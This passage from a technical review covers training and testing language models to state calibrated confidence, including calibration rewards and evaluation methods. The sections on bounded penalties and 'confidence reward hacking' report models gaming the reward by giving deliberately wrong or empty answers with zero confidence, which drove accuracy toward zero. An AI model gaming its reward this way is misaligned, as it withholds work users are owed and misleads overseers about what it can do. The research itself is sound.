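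The two teams also agree that it helps to train the model itself, not just a classifier on top of it. Kapoor and colleagues found that classifiers trained on unchanged activations typically generalised poorly. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the average ECE was 0.108 for ConfTuner and 0.131 for the better of two such classifiers. Xi and colleagues' probes did well on new factual questions without changing the model, but they used activations from the middle layers instead of the last layer, which these classifiers used.

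Training the model risks changing more than the marker. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions, which lowered the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%. Li and colleagues used a similar safeguard for Llama, which otherwise sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself.

### Marking uncertainty during reasoning

The markers described so far come after an answer or in place of one. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared a confidence score given at the end with an "uncertain" marker that the model writes while still reasoning, in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained both by reinforcement learning rather than from labelled examples, with a form of the Brier score as the reward for the confidence score.

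For the marker, a correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and −2 without it. A response with more than two markers also incurred a penalty. If the chance of a right answer is $p$ and the marker doesn't change it, using the marker pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p)$$

that is, when $p$ is below about 0.57. So the marker doesn't mean that the model is probably wrong in any absolute sense. With these rewards, a model with a 60% chance of being right should leave it out, and different rewards would move the threshold.

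Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%. Part of that gain may have come from better formatting, because the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

Guo and colleagues then used both signals to decide when to look up documents. They tested 500 questions from each of five sets.

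| Method | Exact-match accuracy | Questions with a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Never look anything up | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always look something up | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier selective method | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Trained score at the end | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained marker during reasoning | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Looking things up for every question can lower accuracy, as it did on TriviaQA, from 54.8% to 43.0%. The end score did slightly better overall with fewer lookups. The comparison doesn't include the trained models with a lookup on every question, so the gain could come from better timing of lookups or better use of the documents.

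In a separate calibration test without lookups, Guo and colleagues compared their reward-trained end score with two supervised methods. The supervised methods reduced the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 from 88.5% to less than 9%, but accuracy fell from 24.5% to 21.1% with one and 22.4% with the other. The reward-trained score reduced the share to 3.2%, and accuracy rose to 27.4%. The loss of accuracy with supervised training isn't inevitable, because Guo and colleagues tested their own versions of other teams' methods, and Xi and colleagues' supervised method didn't lower accuracy.

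### A marker per answer, per claim or per step

For short factual answers, the evidence best supports using one marker per answer. This needs only one verdict per answer, and it is enough to decide whether to trust the answer, refuse or pass the question to another model. The marker should come after the answer. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, putting the "I don't know" token first raised the share of correct HaluEval answers that carried the token from 11% to 27%. When Li and colleagues had Llama state its confidence before answering, its average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177.

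A single mark becomes less useful as answers get longer. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A mark of 0.6 would be accurate for the whole answer, but it would make every claim look doubtful and wouldn't help the reader find any that are wrong. Reports and biographies need a marker for each claim. Labelling each claim takes much more work, and grading errors add up. With a grader that is right about 94% of claims, an answer with ten claims has about a 54% chance of getting ten correct labels. None of the methods in this section trains on verdicts for individual claims, so a builder would have to test whether their gains carry over to markers for each claim.

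A marker per reasoning step makes sense when something, such as a search tool, can act on it before the model finishes. Otherwise, the end score is simpler and did at least as well in Guo and colleagues' lookup test. Their reward depended on whether the final answer was right and how many markers the response contained, but not on where they appeared, so a marker can't be read as a judgement of a particular step. The first markers were spread throughout the responses rather than all added at the end, but this doesn't show that they appeared where the reasoning went wrong. A builder who needs to locate errors would have to label individual steps, or at least check a sample of markers by hand.

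## Training the marker by reward

The supervised methods in the previous section teach a model to imitate labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and confidence, and a program scores them. Training on this score can change the answers as well as the confidence, so a badly chosen scoring rule can make the model less accurate.

### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

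Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the model does better on average by guessing even when its best guess has only a 5% chance of being right. The reward also ignores confidence, so it doesn't penalize the model for sounding certain.

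*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking two models who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. A model trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith and put its confidence at 100%. A model trained with the paper's own reward also gave a wrong name, but put its confidence at 25%.

### The RLCR reward

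The team calls its method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. A correct answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

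$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table gives the average reward for three stated numbers.

| Stated confidence | True chance 0.7 | True chance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

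A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$, so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance gets 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets nothing. Even a poor guess gets slightly more, so RLCR doesn't stop a model from guessing, but it does reward the model for marking the guess with low confidence.

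The correctness term is essential because without it a model can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Such an answer, marked 0, earns 0, while an honest model earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.21 at $p = 0.7$. When Damani and colleagues removed the term and continued training a model that already answered well, its accuracy fell to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated.

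### Why the penalty must be bounded

The Brier score is one of many "proper" scoring rules, which all reward an honest probability. Another is the logarithmic score. With a correctness reward of 1, it gives $1+\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The model should still state $q = p$, but at $p = 0.5$ an honest answer earns

$$0.5(1+\ln 0.5) + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$$

A deliberately wrong answer marked 0 earns 0, so the model does better by giving one when $p$ is below about 0.65.

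To see what separates the two rules, let $f(q)$ be the reward for a correct answer and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. An honest model earns $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. A small change in the stated number makes no difference at its best value, so the slope is

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

Greater accuracy therefore increases the reward only if a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one with the same stated confidence $p$. Under RLCR, the difference is $2p$, which is never negative. Under the logarithmic rule, it is $1+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.27 and falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A larger correctness reward lowers this threshold but can't remove it. With a bounded penalty such as the squared error, a finite correctness reward is enough to keep the difference from being negative.

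Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When trained with the logarithmic rule, it gave invalid answers almost every time and got nothing right. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. However, the logarithmic rule did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

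### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs of text, and the team had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. For comparison, they trained one model only for correctness and a separate classifier of the same size to rate that model's answers. Each pair in the table gives the result on the training subject, then the average over other datasets.

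| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | |
| None | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| *Mathematics* | | | |
| None | 56.1% / 47.8% | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
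| Correctness only | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% / 52.5% | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% / 50.9% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the training subject with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did better than the alternatives on other subjects, but its average ECE there was still above 0.2, which is large. Training only for correctness worsened calibration on other subjects.

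Calibration also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The best evidence about stored beliefs comes from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, because the model answers those questions without documents. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. On SimpleQA, where it got 12.1% of the questions right, its ECE was 0.34. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been underconfident there. The correctness-only model had a lower ECE on that dataset, 0.09, because it was nearly always confident and most of its answers happened to be right.

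RLCR models also write an analysis of what might be wrong with their answer before they state their confidence as a number. When the HotpotQA-trained model skipped this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

The reward depends only on the number and on whether the answer is right. So, as with Xi and colleagues' method, good calibration after this training isn't evidence that the model reads its own internal state.

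### The same rule from a range of risk thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the RLCR reward differently. It starts with a user who wants an answer only if its chance $p$ of being right is at least $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know" exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model needs to be right three times in four to break even.

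The team first put a random threshold $t$ in each training prompt. This failed because the model refused about equally often at every threshold, even at $t = 0$, where it should always answer.

They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and let the scoring program apply the threshold. If $q$ is at least $t$, the answer counts and earns 1 or −1. Otherwise it counts as a refusal and earns $2t-1$, which keeps the break-even point at $p = t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

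$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -q^2$$

These are the RLCR rewards. The derivation also shows that they teach the model a number that would be useful to users whatever their tolerance for error.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The "critic" in the table is a second network that the training algorithm uses to predict the reward. The calibration error is a version of the ECE that doesn't need bins. In each pair, the BeyondAIME result comes first.

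| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% / 6.2% | 0.632 / 0.821 | 0.715 / 0.561 |
| Model trained with the averaged reward | 39.5% / 5.8% | 0.177 / 0.459 | 0.902 / 0.704 |
| Critic | 38.7% / 3.1% | 0.061 / 0.665 | 0.881 / 0.734 |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% / 43.8% | 0.160 / 0.098 | 0.706 / 0.838 |

On mathematics, the small model ranked its own answers better than GPT-5 did, though GPT-5 had no special training for this test. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that carries over to new subjects, but only the ranking carried over, and only to some extent. The model was still far too confident, with a calibration error of 0.459 when only 5.8% of its answers were right.

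They also trained markers for the individual steps of a solution, using a verdict only on the final answer. They combined the confidence in each step into one number and applied the same reward to it. Multiplying the step confidences can hide overconfidence, since ten steps marked 80% give a total of only 11%. Taking the lowest step confidence worked better. With GPT-5 grading the steps, the AUROC was 0.788 for the lowest-step method, 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 for the original model. This method can train a marker for each claim without a verdict on each one, but it requires a final answer that depends on all the steps, which a biography doesn't have.

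### Confidence reward hacking

Damani and colleagues' guessing game was artificial, and on real questions they found deliberate errors only when they removed the correctness term. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found such errors on ordinary datasets even with the correctness term in place. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a model answers wrongly or abstains, with low confidence, because that earns more reward than an honest attempt.

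Small changes to the reward can cause it. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the weight of the squared error. An honest model then earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so the model should give up on every question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that the weight must not exceed 1. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA that was missing some source paragraphs, and measured accuracy by difficulty.

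| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the squared error doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score, scaled down | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the doubled error, the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers to easy questions and less than half as many to hard ones. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might welcome that response when the model has no chance of answering correctly, but it also replaced many answers that would have been right.

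Hacking did not always occur where the theory allows it. On the DeepMath-103K mathematics problems, both the doubled error and the full logarithmic score reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled error had hardly any effect, even on hard problems the model usually got wrong. Tan and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

The simplest remedy is to use the RLCR reward with its original weight. For a logarithmic score, dividing the penalty by about 5.3 ensures that a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any stated confidence above 1/203, or about 0.5%. Restricting the stated confidence to values above that point rules out the remaining cases, where a wrong answer could earn more.

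A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training. One of their schemes, which penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, meets all the conditions of the proof, but on easy DeepMath problems the model trained with it was right 33.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only training.

### Models that rarely state low confidence

A model can learn from a reward only if it sometimes produces the output that earns it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was also high for wrong answers.

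They show why training has trouble changing this. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the number $c_i$, $u_i$ the average calibration reward for that number, and $J$ the average over all the numbers the model might state. If $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for $c_i$, before it turns the scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

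Suppose the true chance is 0.3, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. Stating 0.3 brings a much higher reward, but the push towards it is only about 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly moved between a few high confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The trained model still ranked answers better than the original over eight mathematics tests. Reliance on a few high values may also explain why the average stated confidence stayed above 0.9 in Xi and colleagues' attempts at reinforcement learning.

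Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and calculate the share that are right. Each response's target confidence is halfway between that share and 1 if the response is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 60% are right, the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. They then draw equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model trains on low confidence as often as high. They train it on the reasoning and answers from correct responses only, but on the confidence targets from all responses.

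The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and then over eight tests of other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% / 45.4% | 0.344 / 0.469 | 0.719 / 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% / 46.4% | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.799 / 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% / 44.0% | 0.145 / 0.312 | 0.824 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 45.7% | 0.086 / 0.182 | 0.863 / 0.713 |

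The combination had the best calibration and ranking in both groups. CalibSFT also improved the ECE and AUROC of the four other reinforcement learning methods the team tried. Used alone, CalibSFT made the ranking on other subjects worse than before training, so it doesn't replace the reward.

### A second number for the reasoning

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) try to reduce overconfidence by changing the reward. The model states one confidence in its answer, $q$, and another in its reasoning, $r$. Their reward is the RLCR reward minus a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ when the answer is right and of $r^2$ when it is wrong.

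Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with RL-ARC had an average ECE of 0.17 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66. Its accuracy was also slightly higher than with RLCR. In these experiments RLCR reduced accuracy more than Damani and colleagues had found. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 reached 59.5% accuracy on mathematics with correctness-only training, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC.

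The extra terms have a side effect. If both have the same weight $\lambda$, the model does best by stating $r = pq$ and

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

This is below $p$ unless $p$ is 0 or 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, for example, the best answer confidence is 0.4. RL-ARC may improve calibration partly by lowering all the confidence numbers, which helps if the model is otherwise overconfident. Nobody grades the reasoning, so $r$ reflects whether the final answer was right rather than whether the steps were sound.

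### What the proof assumes

The proof that RLCR rewards honest confidence applies to the best possible outcome of training, for a model whose answers someone can grade. Three further conditions determine whether a real model's stated confidence can be trusted.

The model must try enough different numbers during training. The proof identifies the best number but doesn't show that the model will ever try it, and Wang and colleagues found that models often don't. ConfTuner's proof, in the previous section, has a similar gap.

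The training questions must resemble those that users ask. The same RLCR-trained model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA.

The grader must also be correct. Its mistakes carry over to the marker, as mistakes in supervised labels do, because the model earns the most reward by stating the chance that the grader will accept the answer. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, partly because a program can check those almost perfectly.

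The grader fails on claims that nobody can check, because there is no verdict to put into the reward. A developer could substitute another model's opinion or a user's approval. The mathematics would still work, but the model would learn to predict the chance that its answer wins approval. The correctness term would also reward it for giving answers that win approval, whether or not they are true. The developer could instead train only on claims that people can check and hope that the numbers stay accurate on the rest. This avoids a faulty grader, but it relies entirely on the two kinds of claims being alike, which nobody can test directly without a way to check the remaining claims.

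## Testing whether the marker tracks correctness

A marker trained by any of the methods described so far may still fail on questions unlike its training data. A developer should run five tests before trusting one. The first uses questions like those in the training data, and the other four change the wording of the request, the kind of error, the subject, and the length of the answer. The tests apply to any marker, but most published results come from asking models to state their confidence, without special training.

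### Test 1: familiar questions with a checked answer key

The marker should rank right answers above wrong ones on ordinary questions, and its numbers should match the model's accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 100 TriviaQA questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model wrote an answer and a confidence number. In a second request, it estimated the probability that its answer was true, a stated version of P(True). The team also sampled three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the first.

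A program graded the answers against a list of accepted ones, and the team then read every answer it had marked wrong. Seven of these 26 answers were right. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. The team also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. These changes raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet. Grading a confident right answer as wrong makes a model look overconfident. But nobody checked the answers that the program had accepted, so some wrong ones may still count as right.

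The table gives ECE, then AUROC, for the remaining 99 questions.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.029 / 0.956 | 0.048 / 0.937 |
| P(True), stated afterwards | 0.133 / 0.920 | 0.075 / 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.064 / 0.765 | 0.144 / 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.032 / 0.973 | 0.075 / 0.926 |

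Stated confidence did well for both models. DeepSeek's P(True) shows why a developer needs more than one score to judge a marker. It ranked the answers well but averaged only 0.776, far below the model's accuracy of 0.909. Its Brier score was 0.132, worse than the 0.083 that comes from marking every answer 0.909.

These figures are very uncertain, because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. If DeepSeek had made a tenth error and marked it above every right answer, its AUROC would have been 0.86 instead of 0.956. A developer should therefore plan the test around the number of errors rather than the number of questions. At DeepSeek's accuracy, collecting 100 errors would take about 1,100 questions.

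Other studies have found much worse results for stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes it as near chance on questions where probes reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the difference may come from how much the model reasons before answering. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions and found an AUROC of only 0.56 when the model answered without reasoning first. On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of forced reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. A developer should therefore test the marker with the same model, prompt and amount of reasoning that users will get.

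### Test 2: rewording the request

If a mark changes with the phrasing of the request, it partly measures the phrasing. To check, a developer can keep the answer fixed and ask for the confidence again in different words. Meyer and colleagues did this for all 99 answers from each model. In one new prompt, they asked for the chance that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the chance that it was incorrect and subtracted the result from 1.

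The scores differed from the original P(True) by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and prompt. If an application showed users every answer with a score of at least 0.8 and sent the rest to a human checker, rewording the prompt would have moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across that threshold. For DeepSeek, the first rewording moved nine answers across it, as many as the model had got wrong. Some of the movement for Sonnet may be random, because the team couldn't set the model to respond the same way each time. Repeating the original prompt would show how much of the movement is random.

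*Look It Up* (2025) gives more reassuring figures. It tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, and each model's confidence scores under two equivalent prompts had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. But a uniform shift in scores doesn't affect the correlation. If a new wording lowered every score by 0.1, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet every answer with a score between 0.8 and 0.9 would drop below the 0.8 threshold. The share of decisions that change between prompts is a better measure of failure.

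A marker can also pass the rewording test because it hardly ever changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) therefore add a test that changes the answer instead of the wording. They compared ten kinds of marker on 11 models, sampling ten answers per question. Their sensitivity score is based on the gap in confidence between a model's most common and least common answers, after allowing for variation among equivalent answers. A score near 0 means the marker barely depends on which answer it is marking.

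On the science questions in SciQ, stated confidence varied by only about 0.01 when the team reworded the instruction to answer. But it also hardly varied between answers with different meanings, with a sensitivity of just 0.03. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.18, and a probe on the answer's last token had 0.21. P(IK) had a sensitivity of zero because it is computed from the question alone.

As the section on probes showed, a marker can have this fault and still be well calibrated and rank answers well. Xia and colleagues simulated a marker that depends on how hard each question is but not on the answer, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

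### Test 3: errors that every sample repeats

The developer should also test the marker separately on errors the model makes every time. In Meyer and colleagues' study, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three additional answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. One of the repeated errors was about the origin of ambulances.

These errors explain most of the poor ranking by sampling agreement for DeepSeek. An error with full agreement can at best tie with a right answer. Even if the other five errors had all ranked below every right answer, the AUROC would have been only

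$$\frac{5}{9} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{9} \approx 0.78$$

The measured value was 0.765. Drawing more samples would help only if the model eventually gave a different answer.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer of the errors that repeat across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al.) compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

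The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Signal | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Sampling agreement was bound to do badly here because the team selected errors that the model repeated in every sample, while some right answers vary between samples. The probe results are more informative. Probes still detected many repeated errors, but they did worse when trained on questions from the other dataset. Having a second model read the answer helped because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B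 repeated one.

A marker fails this test if its AUROC on repeated errors is near 0.5, even if its overall score is high. This can happen when most of the errors in the test set are not repeated.

A model may also give the same right answer every time and still abandon it when others disagree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they showed the model fabricated responses in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible but wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

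The 33.8% figure comes from a pilot experiment with one model and is better treated as a warning than as a typical result, because the main experiments found smaller losses. When six other agents all gave the same wrong answer, the same model was still right 62% of the time on the facts it seemed to hold least firmly and 81% on those it seemed to hold most firmly.

To estimate how firmly a model holds a fact, Xu and colleagues asked about related facts. If $\hat p_0$ is the share of right answers to the original question and $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$ are the shares for $m$ related questions, the score is

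$$S = \hat p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

For example, one model always named Belfast as the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a certain railroad began. But when asked whether Belfast was in Waldo County, it answered no. After reading a text that placed Burnham Junction in the county and Belfast outside it, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

The team compared the highest-scoring 35% of facts with the lowest-scoring 35%. Across the four models tested, a milder version of the peer pressure reduced accuracy by 11% to 19% on the high-scoring facts and by 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones. The high-scoring facts tended to be better known and easier, so familiarity may account for some of the difference.

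Perfect agreement was an accurate marker of correctness here, because all 995 original answers were right. The mark could mislead if it were carried over to an answer the model gives in a different context. A developer should therefore add misleading material to the prompt, ask the question again, recompute the mark, and check whether it falls when the answer becomes wrong.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) provides some evidence that models' stated confidence falls progressively when persuasion changes their answers. But asking for confidence made models easier to persuade on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Because the request can change the answers, the developer should run the test both with and without it.

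### Test 4: new subjects and harder questions

A marker can respond to true and false claims in the same way on two sets of questions and still need different numbers for each. Suppose it gives a high mark to 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a share $a$ of all claims is true, the chance that a claim with a high mark is true is

$$\frac{0.9a}{0.9a + 0.2(1-a)}$$

About 98% of claims with a high mark are true when nine in ten of all claims are true, but only 66% are when three in ten are. A developer who tested the marker only on easy questions would greatly overestimate how reliable a high mark is on hard ones.

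Xia and colleagues' results for stated confidence show a similar pattern. Averaged over their 11 models, its AUROC was 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. But its ECE was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. Training for calibration doesn't necessarily prevent this, as RLCR's results on SimpleQA showed.

Phrases such as "fairly confident" have the same problem. People disagree about what they mean, but a reader could learn a model's usage if it were consistent. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested for this consistency with seven models and seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. For each phrase, they measured the share of answers containing it that were right on one set of questions, then used that share as the phrase's confidence on another set.

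On new questions from the same dataset, this gave an average ECE of 0.08. On questions from other datasets, the ECE rose to 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for confidence numbers that the models stated directly. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A phrase's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole dataset, so an answer marked "fairly confident" could be much less likely to be correct on a hard legal question than on an easy general one. The more accurate models used phrases more consistently, and GPT-4o's ECE on other datasets was 0.12.

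Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated this kind of analysis with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They compared the phrases with sampling agreement instead of correctness. For each sentence containing a phrase, they measured how many freshly sampled responses did not contradict the sentence. Predicting this agreement from the phrase gave an average error of 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets.

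Liu and Cohan found a more stable order of phrases than Liu and colleagues did, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But they counted having no hedge as a phrase. When they left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is informative across subjects, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information. The correlation for a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, didn't fall.

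Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty. In all four models tested, the phrases differed less with this prompt in how much agreement among sampled answers they indicated. Better agreement scores wouldn't have been enough to show that the phrases track correctness, because a model can repeat the same error across samples.

A developer should report results separately for each subject and level of difficulty, since overconfidence on one dataset and underconfidence on another can cancel out in an average. If the marker still ranks answers well on a new subject but its numbers are inaccurate, the developer can use checked answers from that subject to correct the scale. If the ranking fails too, the developer shouldn't use the marker on that subject.

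### Test 5: single claims in a long answer

Markers for single claims need their own test, because a marker that does well on average over short answers may still miss the one false sentence in a biography. In a small initial test, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five separate claims about each of 20 people and give each claim a confidence number. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against the person's Wikipedia article without seeing the confidence numbers.

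Sonnet classed 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted by the article. The team checked these by hand and found that 15 had support or couldn't be settled from the article. Without this check, the test would have counted 20 false claims instead of 5. The team didn't check the other labels in the same way, so some false claims may have been labelled as supported.

The article supported 83 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, and one contradicted claim had a confidence of at least 0.90. The AUROC was 0.884, so confidence ranked the claims fairly well despite the modest gap between the averages. A threshold of 0.8 could still let most of the false claims through. With only five false claims, none of these figures is precise.

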